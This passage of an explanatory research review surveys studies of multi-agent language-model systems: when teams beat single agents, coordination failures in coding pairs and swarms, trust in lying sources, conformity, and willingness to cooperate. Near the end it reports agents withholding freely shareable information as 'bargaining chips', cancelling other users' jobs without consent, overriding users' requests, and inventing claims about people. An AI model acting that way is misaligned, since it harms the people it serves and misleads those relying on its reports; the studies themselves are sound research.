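In all of these pairs, the agents had to talk because neither knew enough alone. Often, though, a single agent could do the whole job, and a designer adds more agents hoping for a better result. Kim and colleagues used their 260 configurations to test when the extra agents help. They ran each of their five arrangements, one of which was a single agent, on nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per trial, regardless of the number of agents.

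The results ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 70.0%, both relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Score of one agent | Change with independent agents | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
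| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The change averaged −0.3% over all benchmarks and arrangements. The most important factor was whether the task divides naturally. In the financial tasks, one worker could read the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator put the findings together. In Minecraft, crafting a wall means looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting, in that order. The orchestrator still assigned the recipe to one worker and the inventory, which everyone could already see, to another, and left one to do the actual work.

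The fixed token budget explains part of the losses. A system with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns on average and a single agent took 7.2, so the same number of tokens had to cover nearly four times as many turns. The experiment shows what happens when a team splits one agent's budget. Teams might do better if each added agent had a full budget, but they would cost more to run.

Kim and colleagues used a regression over all configurations to derive a rule of thumb that more agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a benchmark. The three benchmarks above that threshold fit the rule fairly well, although agents that debated as equals still gained 5.6% on WorkBench. A score below the threshold doesn't guarantee that more agents will help, as the command-line tasks show. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted whether extra agents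 would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%), but each score was based on only 20 tasks.

The exact threshold is less certain than people usually assume. The regression term that represents it, which multiplies the single agent's score by the number of agents, is significant in the ordinary analysis (p = 0.004) but not once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. Some such effect must still exist, because other agents have little room to improve on an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

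More capable models therefore have less need for teams on tasks of a given difficulty, but teams can still be useful because people also take on harder tasks. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, both alone and in teams. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team arrangement, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. All three have the same score on a general index of capability, yet the two Gemini models, which did worse alone on this benchmark, gained far more from teams. A model's performance on the task at hand seems to predict the value of extra agents better than its general capability does.

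### The 17-fold error amplification

The most quoted result of this work is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while with an orchestrator the factor is 4.4. These factors can't be ratios of how often whole tasks fail. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a system that failed on every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, or 1.18 times as often, and systems with an orchestrator failed on 53.7%, almost the same rate as single agents. Even if single agents had rarely failed, pooling the work of three agents, as these systems did, could at most have tripled the failure rate, by the bound of n.

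The preprint defines two amplification factors. The task-level factor is the ratio of failure rates,

A_task = E_multi / E_single,

where E is the share of tasks that end in failure. The trace-level factor, the source of the 17.2 and the 4.4, describes how much extra computational work arises from failures of coordination. The researchers estimated it by analyzing the tokens in the records of each run. For details of the estimate, the definition points to section 4.4, but that section contains only the values and their confidence intervals (14.3 to 20.1 for independent agents and 3.8 to 5.0 with an orchestrator). It has no formula. Nobody can therefore recompute the factor from the text or convert it into the chance that an answer is wrong.

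The same section reports factual errors, which are closer to what most readers will think of as mistakes. Independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent. Agents in the three arrangements that let them check each other's results made 22.7% fewer on average. These figures support the claim that checking helps, but the effect is much smaller than 17-fold.

Error amplification had no significant effect on performance once the regression accounted for the other measures (p = 0.658), and Kim and colleagues attribute the differences between arrangements mainly to efficiency and overhead. They also assigned each arrangement a single amplification factor and used it for every model and benchmark. The factor of 17.2, for example, is the same for GPT-5 nano as for GPT-5, so it can't show whether stronger models pass on fewer errors.

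The abstract of the journal version mentions neither 17.2 nor 4.4. It reports "baseline-scaled error amplification", an interaction between the amplification factor and a single agent's score. The coefficient in the preprint is negative (−0.080), so arrangements with high amplification do the most damage on tasks that one agent already does well. This is plausible, since there are more correct answers to lose on such tasks. The effect remains significant when the analysis allows for similarities within each benchmark (p = 0.030), but the researchers tested 19 effects, and this isn't among the three that remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing.

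### Coding in pairs

In a software project, agents have to fit their work together as well as share information. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had one feature to add and saw only its own assignment. It worked on its own copy of the code but could message its partner at any time. A program then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. The features were compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions changed overlapping code, so agents that didn't coordinate were likely to make conflicting changes. For comparison, a single agent implemented both features.

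Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. The success rate fell by a similar proportion for pairs of MiniMax-M2 agents. The gap between pairs and single agents was smaller for the other two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-30B, but they also solved far fewer tasks alone.

Here the stronger models lost more by working in pairs, whereas on the puzzles they lost less. Task difficulty probably explains the difference. A model that can't write either feature does no worse with a partner. As it improves, it learns to complete tasks alone that it still fails as a pair, so the gap grows. Once it can complete nearly every task alone, as GPT-5 does on the puzzles, further progress has to come from better teamwork, which narrows the gap. This explanation fits Khatua and colleagues' data, in which the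 gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

The agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages, and most of the models produced fewer conflicting edits when they could talk. Pairs whose first message contained a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. But messaging did not significantly change how often the finished code worked. Agents agreed on who would edit which lines but neglected what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines but never discussed which parameter values to use, and its merged program failed.

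Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. Poor communication, such as an unanswered question, was the main cause in only 26%. A more capable model might well keep better track of its partner's plans, but it would find it harder to check whether they had been carried out, because an agent that reads "I added the handler at line 50" cannot see its partner's copy of the code. The researchers suspect that models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful here. They suggest that agents paste the exact interface they have agreed on and test the combined code before calling it safe. Better prompts helped only marginally, unlike in the puzzles.

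On 46 of the tasks, success fell as groups grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop may just reflect more work. If each agent added its own feature, as in the main experiment, and features failed independently, success would have fallen to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four even if coordination got no harder, a smaller drop than the one observed.

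### Swarms of 10 to 80 agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers newer models and much larger groups. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. The swarms ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Sonnet 5.

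The researchers tracked the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) that the agents merged, and code sharing, which measures how much agents worked on the same files. To calculate an agent's code-sharing score, they took the fraction of each file that other agents had written and averaged these fractions, giving more weight to files where the agent had written a larger fraction itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, while an agent that never worked on a shared file would score 0.

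Agents running the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but rarely got their changes accepted. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared work.

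Keeping to one's own files isn't necessarily a failure. Human programmers also divide projects to avoid getting in each other's way, and Khatua and colleagues found such divisions in their successful pairs. It becomes a problem when the parts have to fit together. All the finished games were bad, with inscrutable interfaces and steep learning curves, so we can't tell from them which approach worked better. The results show that newer models avoid or resolve conflicts better, but not that they build better software together. Assigning the agents to specialist teams or making one of them chief executive produced much the same outcome as telling them to organize themselves.

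Collaboration went better where agents didn't depend on each other's work. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, shared their findings on a forum and reviewed each other's reports. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents that searched separately found 21 with 6.5 million. This comparison favors the collaborating agents, because about half of the flaws they found were outside the core code, and the separate agents were restricted to that code. Within the core code, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so using the two methods together would have been worthwhile. The choice of model also made a large difference, as collaborating agents running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

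### Training models to collaborate

Developers mostly train models to follow instructions and complete tasks, and a model may get little practice with partners who know things it doesn't. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that practice with CoSIR, a method that uses a simple game. A hidden table rates four options on five attributes, with −1 for poor, 0 for average and +1 for good. Two to four agents see different parts of the table, talk, and then try to choose the option with the highest total.

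The difficulty is to reward individual messages, since a team can win despite a useless message or lose despite a helpful one. In this game, a program can work out how likely each option is to be the best, given what an agent knows. If P_i is the probability that the program assigns to the correct option on the basis of agent i's information, the "surprisal" of the whole team is

Φ = −Σ log₂ P_i.

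A message earns a reward equal to the amount by which it lowers Φ. Suppose an agent reveals a rating that raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates. Each teammate's surprisal drops from 2 bits to 1, so the message earns 2 bits. It earns nothing if both already knew the rating. An agent gets no credit for a lucky guess and is penalized for inventing a rating. A question earns a reward based on the value of a truthful answer, and agents earn further rewards for using what they have learned in their own choices and sums.

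Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and tested them on seven collaborative tasks they hadn't been trained on. All three models' average scores rose on every task. The gains across the seven tasks totaled 25 to 32 points, compared with 2 to 11 points when the training rewarded only the team's final result. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions moved by less than one point, so collaboration can improve while general capability stays about the same.

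The untrained Qwen models allow a rough comparison between the effects of size and training. On HiddenBench, where a group has to pool private facts to reach a decision, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and the 4-billion one 64.6%. Training raised these scores to 75.0% and 71.9%. On the puzzles from *The Collaboration Tax*, size mattered more than training. Before training, the larger model scored 35.5% and the smaller one 17.4%. Training added only 3 to 5 points to either score, and for the larger model that gain is within the variation between runs. A more capable model may therefore help most when agents must reason their way to a joint solution, while training may help most when they mainly need to share what they know and listen to each other.

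After training, 62.0% of conversations still had a coordination failure by MAST's categories, down from 67.8%. Agents ignored their teammates' input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%, but they withheld information and repeated steps as often as before. The method also depends on a game in which a program can calculate the value of every fact. Developers would need another way to judge the value of a message in a software project or a legal case.

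## Are more capable models better judges of what other agents tell them?

Agents that share information still have to decide what to believe. Anthropic ran two experiments on this in the study that included the game-building swarms. An agent had to stop believing a source that lied in the first, and a group had to give enough weight to facts that only one member knew in the second.

### A scout that lies

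A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Its only information came from four scouts, which were scripts, not models. The scouts reported on overlapping parts of the world. Three were honest, and the fourth lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered for the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it, because a single contradiction doesn't show which of the two scouts is lying. Suppose the north road takes 40 minutes and the south road 45. Two honest scouts report 40 minutes for the north road, but the liar reports 70. "Trust everyone" gets an average of 50 minutes and wrongly takes the south road. If the liar has already been contradicted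 by both honest scouts, "Learn who lies" ignores its report, gets 40 minutes and takes the north road.

As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on the routing task stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 0.62. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two policies, and the models ranked in the same order in every scenario Anthropic tried. Better models therefore notice contradictions between sources, even without a hint to look for them.

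The test was fairly easy for the listener, since honest scouts outnumbered the liar three to one. If two scouts had agreed on the same lie, an honest one could have looked like the liar. A fraudster might also behave honestly for months and lie only about a large payment. A travel agent that gets one quote from one booking agent has no other quote to compare it with.

### Facts that only one agent knows

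In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone knows favor the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know separately. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the design in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information, according to *Consilience* (2026). Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which chose between two options in hiring, investment or property buying.

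As an illustration, suppose four agents must choose between a house on Elm Street and one on Oak Street, and every fact counts equally.

| Fact | Who knows it | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| New kitchen | Everyone | Elm Street |
| Large garden | Everyone | Elm Street |
| Close to the station | Everyone | Elm Street |
| Garage | Everyone | Oak Street |
| New roof | Agent 1 | Oak Street |
| Lower property tax | Agent 2 | Oak Street |
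| Cheaper heating | Agent 3 | Oak Street |
| No flood risk | Agent 4 | Oak Street |

Each agent sees three points for Elm Street and two for Oak Street, so all four initially favor Elm Street. All the facts together favor Oak Street by five to three. If only agent 1 shares its facts, the other three see a tie, while agent 1 has learned nothing and still prefers Elm Street. Three agents must share their facts before every agent prefers Oak Street. The group can therefore fail because agents don't mention facts that seem unimportant next to an apparent consensus, or because the others hear those facts and give them too little weight.

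In Anthropic's test, a single agent with all the facts chose the right option nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for it in about 85% of 400 episodes, a loss of about 15 points from working as a group. Groups running on other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%. If four agents each tossed a coin, at least three would pick the right option 31% of the time, so most of the discussions were of little use. Anthropic concludes that performance rises with model intelligence, but most of the rise came from Mythos 5.

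People also find such tasks hard. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), human groups chose among three towns or similar options. Their accuracy was 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after, compared with 60.4% when people had all the facts. The tasks differ too much to say whether Mythos 5 is better than people at this.

Anthropic's scores don't show how many groups failed because agents kept facts to themselves rather than because they misjudged what others told them. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) separates these two causes better. In each round, agents recorded a private answer, a public answer and which of their documents to share. Discussion helped less when agents hid their disagreement.

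### Suspicion and openness

Anthropic argues that the listener that believes the lying scout is too trusting, while the group that disregards a lone member's evidence is not trusting enough. More suspicion would protect agents against liars but also make them dismiss the only agent that knows about the roof. Anthropic therefore wants trust to depend on the source and the situation, as it does among people. A court, for example, discounts testimony from a witness with a stake in the outcome but still protects a lone witness.

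The conflict is less severe than this suggests when agents exchange facts. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout because others contradict it. In the house example, nobody contradicts agent 1 about the roof, because the others know nothing about it. An agent that rejected contradicted claims and accepted the rest could do well in both experiments. Mythos 5 did best in both, which would be surprising if models differed only in how suspicious they were. But an agent following this rule would also believe any lie that nobody else could check. Without outside evidence, it couldn't tell the liar from a truthful agent that knew something the others didn't.

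The conflict is much stronger when agents exchange only answers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured it in 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters (*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*). Each model answered questions alone, then again after reading that several peers had all given a different answer. Resistance is the share of right answers that the model kept when the peers were wrong. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrected when the peers were right.

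| Questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8% | 94.3% |

Models followed the group more when they were less able to check the answer themselves, whether the group was right or wrong. Hussain and Nielbo then tried five prompts meant to make models more independent. Every prompt that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. The strongest, which asked models to reflect, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Their own prompt, which told models to judge the answers on their merits, also raised resistance but lowered receptivity.

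Only step-by-step reasoning improved both, and only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the model could often work out the answer. In those subjects, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, though the second gain could plausibly be close to zero. In subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither significantly. The researchers divided the subjects this way after seeing the pattern, but someone who knew nothing of the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way from the written rule. Their explanation is that reasoning gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. A search or a tool call should do the same, though they didn't test this.

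More accurate models were better at resisting peers who were wrong (a correlation of 0.67 on MMLU) but less receptive to peers who were right (−0.42). They may be less receptive partly because they get only the harder questions wrong, and they may rate the right answers to those as unlikely. The number of parameters a model used had no clear relation to how often it gave in to its peers.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports the same trade-off in four small models tested with six simulated peers.

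| Model | Right answers abandoned when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. Gemma mostly ignored its peers, and Qwen followed them nearly everywhere.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when peers had mixed opinions, a rise of 47 points. When peers unanimously gave the right answer, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% with the mixed group, a rise of only 19 points. But the mixed group already pushed models toward the truth, because three of its members gave the right answer and the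 other three each gave a different wrong one. That left right peers less room to help and wrong peers more room to do harm. The rates with unanimous peers, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer together than the two increases, and the questions that models first got wrong were probably harder.

### Trust that depends on the wrong things

Models already treat sources differently, as Anthropic recommends, but often for bad reasons. When Qu and colleagues gave one peer in the mixed group a title such as "team leader" or "research director", models abandoned more right answers (20.6% instead of 15.6%) and corrected slightly fewer wrong ones (30.4% instead of 32.7%). *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint in which models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from "scientists" or "judges" than from "kids" or "chatbots". *LLMs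 Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that conformity also depends on whether the peers seem to belong to the model's own group. It cites a 1990 experiment that found the same effect in people, with public conformity at 58% when the majority came from a person's own group and 8% when it came from another.

Trusting some sources more than others helps an agent only if it bases that trust on something that predicts accuracy, such as a source's record of past claims, and can tell who the source really is.

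In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, peers who said they were certain persuaded models less often than peers who only stated an answer. Adding a one-line reason made peers slightly more persuasive, even though the answer it supported was wrong.

### Changing a right answer in a debate

The peers in the experiments above followed a script, whereas *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) had models debate each other. Groups of three agents answered questions, read each other's answers and reasons over two rounds, and then voted. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in ten combinations.

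On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after the debate than if they had voted on their first answers. On school mathematics, six of the ten did better. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that only correct answers would score points, but they still gave up right answers.

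Debate lowered accuracy least for the strongest model, GPT-4o mini. Compared with voting without debate, the accuracy of three GPT-4o mini agents changed by less than one point on every test, while that of three Llama agents fell by 3.4 to 4.4 points. Several of the smaller losses are within the margin of error. Voting is also a harder baseline to beat than a single agent. On the mathematics problems, three Llama agents scored 84.2% after debate and 87.6% by voting without debate, while one Llama agent alone scored 76.4%.

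*The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, found that copies of one model often did worse on hard benchmarks after debating than a single copy that corrected itself in isolation. But in debates run by Pitre and colleagues, discussion corrected a wrong majority far more often than it overturned a right one. These results show that agreement reached through discussion can be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent answers, but they don't support a general rule that discussion makes agents less accurate.

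### Following the crowd

In August 2026, the press reported that AI agents spontaneously agree with each other, including in Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026). These reports are based on a paper by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in *Science Advances*, "AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale". In the study, each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. The agents then took turns looking at everyone else's choices and choosing again.

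More capable models could generally agree in larger groups. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. The more capable models generally followed the majority more, but this wasn't a mistake because there was no correct option.

Agents behaved differently when they had something to judge. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent picked 4 of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one "world" the agents decided independently. In sixteen others they saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in half of those the most popular songs also came first in the list. The researchers ran all the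 worlds separately for each of 13 models.

To measure herding, they compared each song's share of the recommendations in a world with social influence, p(i), with its share in the independent world, q(i):

D = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)).

D is 0 if the shares are the same and grows as they differ more. If two songs each get half the recommendations when these are made independently, and a herd splits 80 to 20 between them, then D = 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms.

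Models that scored higher on a general index of capability herded less. The rank correlation between score and D was −0.85 with songs in order of popularity and −0.55 with songs in random order, although the weaker correlation just missed significance. When the most popular songs came first, GPT-5 diverged from its independent choices about as much as people did in the original experiment, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

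In 15 of 16 human worlds, however, people corrected themselves, with later choices matching the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. Among the models, the change varied in direction and averaged close to zero when songs were listed in order of popularity. Groups that herded less didn't necessarily recover. The comparison with people is rough, because they listened to the songs and chose how many to try, while the agents read lyrics and always picked four. The models might also have recovered in longer runs.

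Adding agents to a group doesn't necessarily help. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that if each agent attends to only a little of what others say, the group can pool no more than a fixed amount of independent information, however large it gets. According to a City St George's press release about the paper *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), groups running on the same model and doing the same task can reach opposite results only because one is larger.

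The strongest current models still follow a crowd when its answer is plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill a blank in a sentence. They then told each model that ten other participants, all fictional, had chosen a particular word. Models that sometimes wrote that word on their own chose it 49 percentage points more often. The increase was 30 points when a model had never written the word but its meaning was close to that of the model's favorite. There was no increase when the meaning was far off.

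Choosing another suitable word isn't an error, so these numbers don't measure how often a crowd leads frontier models to wrong answers. They do suggest that a plausible falsehood is more dangerous than an absurd one. Conformity tests can also mislead in another way. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models ignored a unanimous wrong majority on easy questions, but gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the famous experiment, so it may have been imitating the textbook result.

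### Which failures shrank

More capable models were harder to fool with inconsistent reports and drifted less from their own judgment when they saw what was popular. They were also better at pooling private facts, although only Mythos 5 did well at it. Groups of more capable models weren't reliably better at recovering once they had gone wrong. Among open-weight models, the more accurate ones were somewhat less open to right answers from peers.

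How much an agent can check seems to matter as much as how capable it is. A more capable travel agent should notice if two booking agents give different refund terms for the same fare. If it has only one quote and can't see the fare rules, its situation is closer to that of Hussain and Nielbo's models on SimpleQA, which gave up 71% of their right answers for the wrong one their peers gave.

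## Are more capable agents also more willing to cooperate?

An agent may fail to help another because it is unable or unwilling to. If a booking agent doesn't mention that a ticket is non-refundable, it may have misread the fare rules or understood them and seen no reason to pass them on. A more capable model should misread the rules less often, but it won't necessarily be more willing to share them. On puzzles with a common goal, pairs of stronger models lose less performance by working together, but these scores don't separate ability from willingness.

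### When helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies agents that have no reason to withhold help. Ten agents running on the same model work at a fictional company for 20 rounds. Each starts with a different set of the company's 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks that require four pieces each, and a public directory shows who holds what. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, and messages are free and unlimited, so the sender neither gains nor loses by helping. The instructions tell every agent to maximize the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

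The best strategy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A script that followed this strategy averaged 204.

To separate inability from unwillingness, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program sends all the requests, the agents mainly have to answer them, so a low score suggests that they are withholding information. When a program answers all the requests, the agents only have to ask and submit, so a low score suggests that they can't do the task. The table shows the tasks completed as a share of the script's 204.

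| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated | Requests answered in normal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 108.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 65.9% |
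| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 77.0% |

(Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeds 100% in the last column because it also sent pieces that nobody had asked for.)

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini were able to do the task but unwilling to share. For o3, the evidence is good. They searched the agents' private notes for phrases about withholding and bargaining, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game was for sale.

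The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to cooperate is weak. Its agents answered nearly all requests in normal play, and only 0.1% of their notes contained such phrases. Because they were already answering requests, unwillingness doesn't explain why their score fell by two thirds when a program took over the requests. They also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they already had every piece, down from 95%. The large number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed them.

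The remedies don't fully match the diagnosis either. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, but that was still half the maximum. Spelling out the best strategy in three steps raised DeepSeek-R1's output by 78% and doubled GPT-5 mini's. GPT-5 mini gained less from the bonus (75%), although it had been diagnosed as unwilling rather than unable. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped several models, perhaps because they stopped competing, but Claude Sonnet 4 did 15% worse, which could be due to chance.

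Output had almost no correlation with the models' general capability (0.16), but with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The experiment shows that a strong model can withhold help even when it gains nothing by doing so, but it can't show whether strong models tend to do this.

### When each agent has its own user

In most real cases, agents work for different people, and helping one person may leave another worse off. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in four environments and plan to release 74 of them as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

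In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens that can't cover all their jobs. In the second, four programmers want their changes merged before a deadline, but the shared test machines can't check them all in time. In the third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and an agent has to move a routine appointment to make room. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one user has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish so the others can spend more.

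The scores below are for teams whose agents could message each other. In the first two environments, the score is the share of the best possible value that the team achieved. In the third, it is the share of urgent patients who were booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked. In the fourth, it is the share of special requests honored.

| Environment | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
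|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, scattered facts | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Group bookings | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

"Scattered" means that the facts that make a case urgent arrived in several calls, often to different agents. For instance, a man asks to move a routine blood test, and his daughter mentions to another agent that he has started a drug that makes the test urgent. In these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best single agent but lost the most when working as a team, falling from 93% of patients booked to 57%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra dropped from 70% to 45%, and Qwen3.8-Max from 76% to 68%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 4 points.

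Much of this loss can happen even when agents are willing to cooperate. In the token-budget environment, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before that agent ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. The clinic results are harder to excuse, because in 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the morning.

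Other behavior looks more like a difference in disposition. In the token-budget environment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without the consent of those users' agents 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the less considerate agents often produced more value for the group.

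In the group bookings, agents changed an order or booking against the special request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. When the prompt included house rules requiring agents to ask before changing another person's items, this rate fell from 74% to 58% for Sonnet 5 teams but stayed the same for Opus 5 teams.

Agents also made claims about people that nothing they had read supported; an agent might report that a colleague is happy to skip dinner when the colleague never said so. At least one such claim appeared in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5, and the house rules hardly changed this. Claude Opus 5 itself judged which claims were unsupported, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgments against human judgments. They also didn't count such claims for the GPT models, so the figures can't show whether better models invent less.

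### Remedies that don't transfer

Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each environment, but what worked in one often failed in another. Adding a team lead, an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own, raised scores in the token-budget environment at every team size. Teams of four and eight outscored the single agent when the lead was told to rank jobs by value. Part of that advantage comes from better instructions, since the single agent was told only to do its best for everyone.

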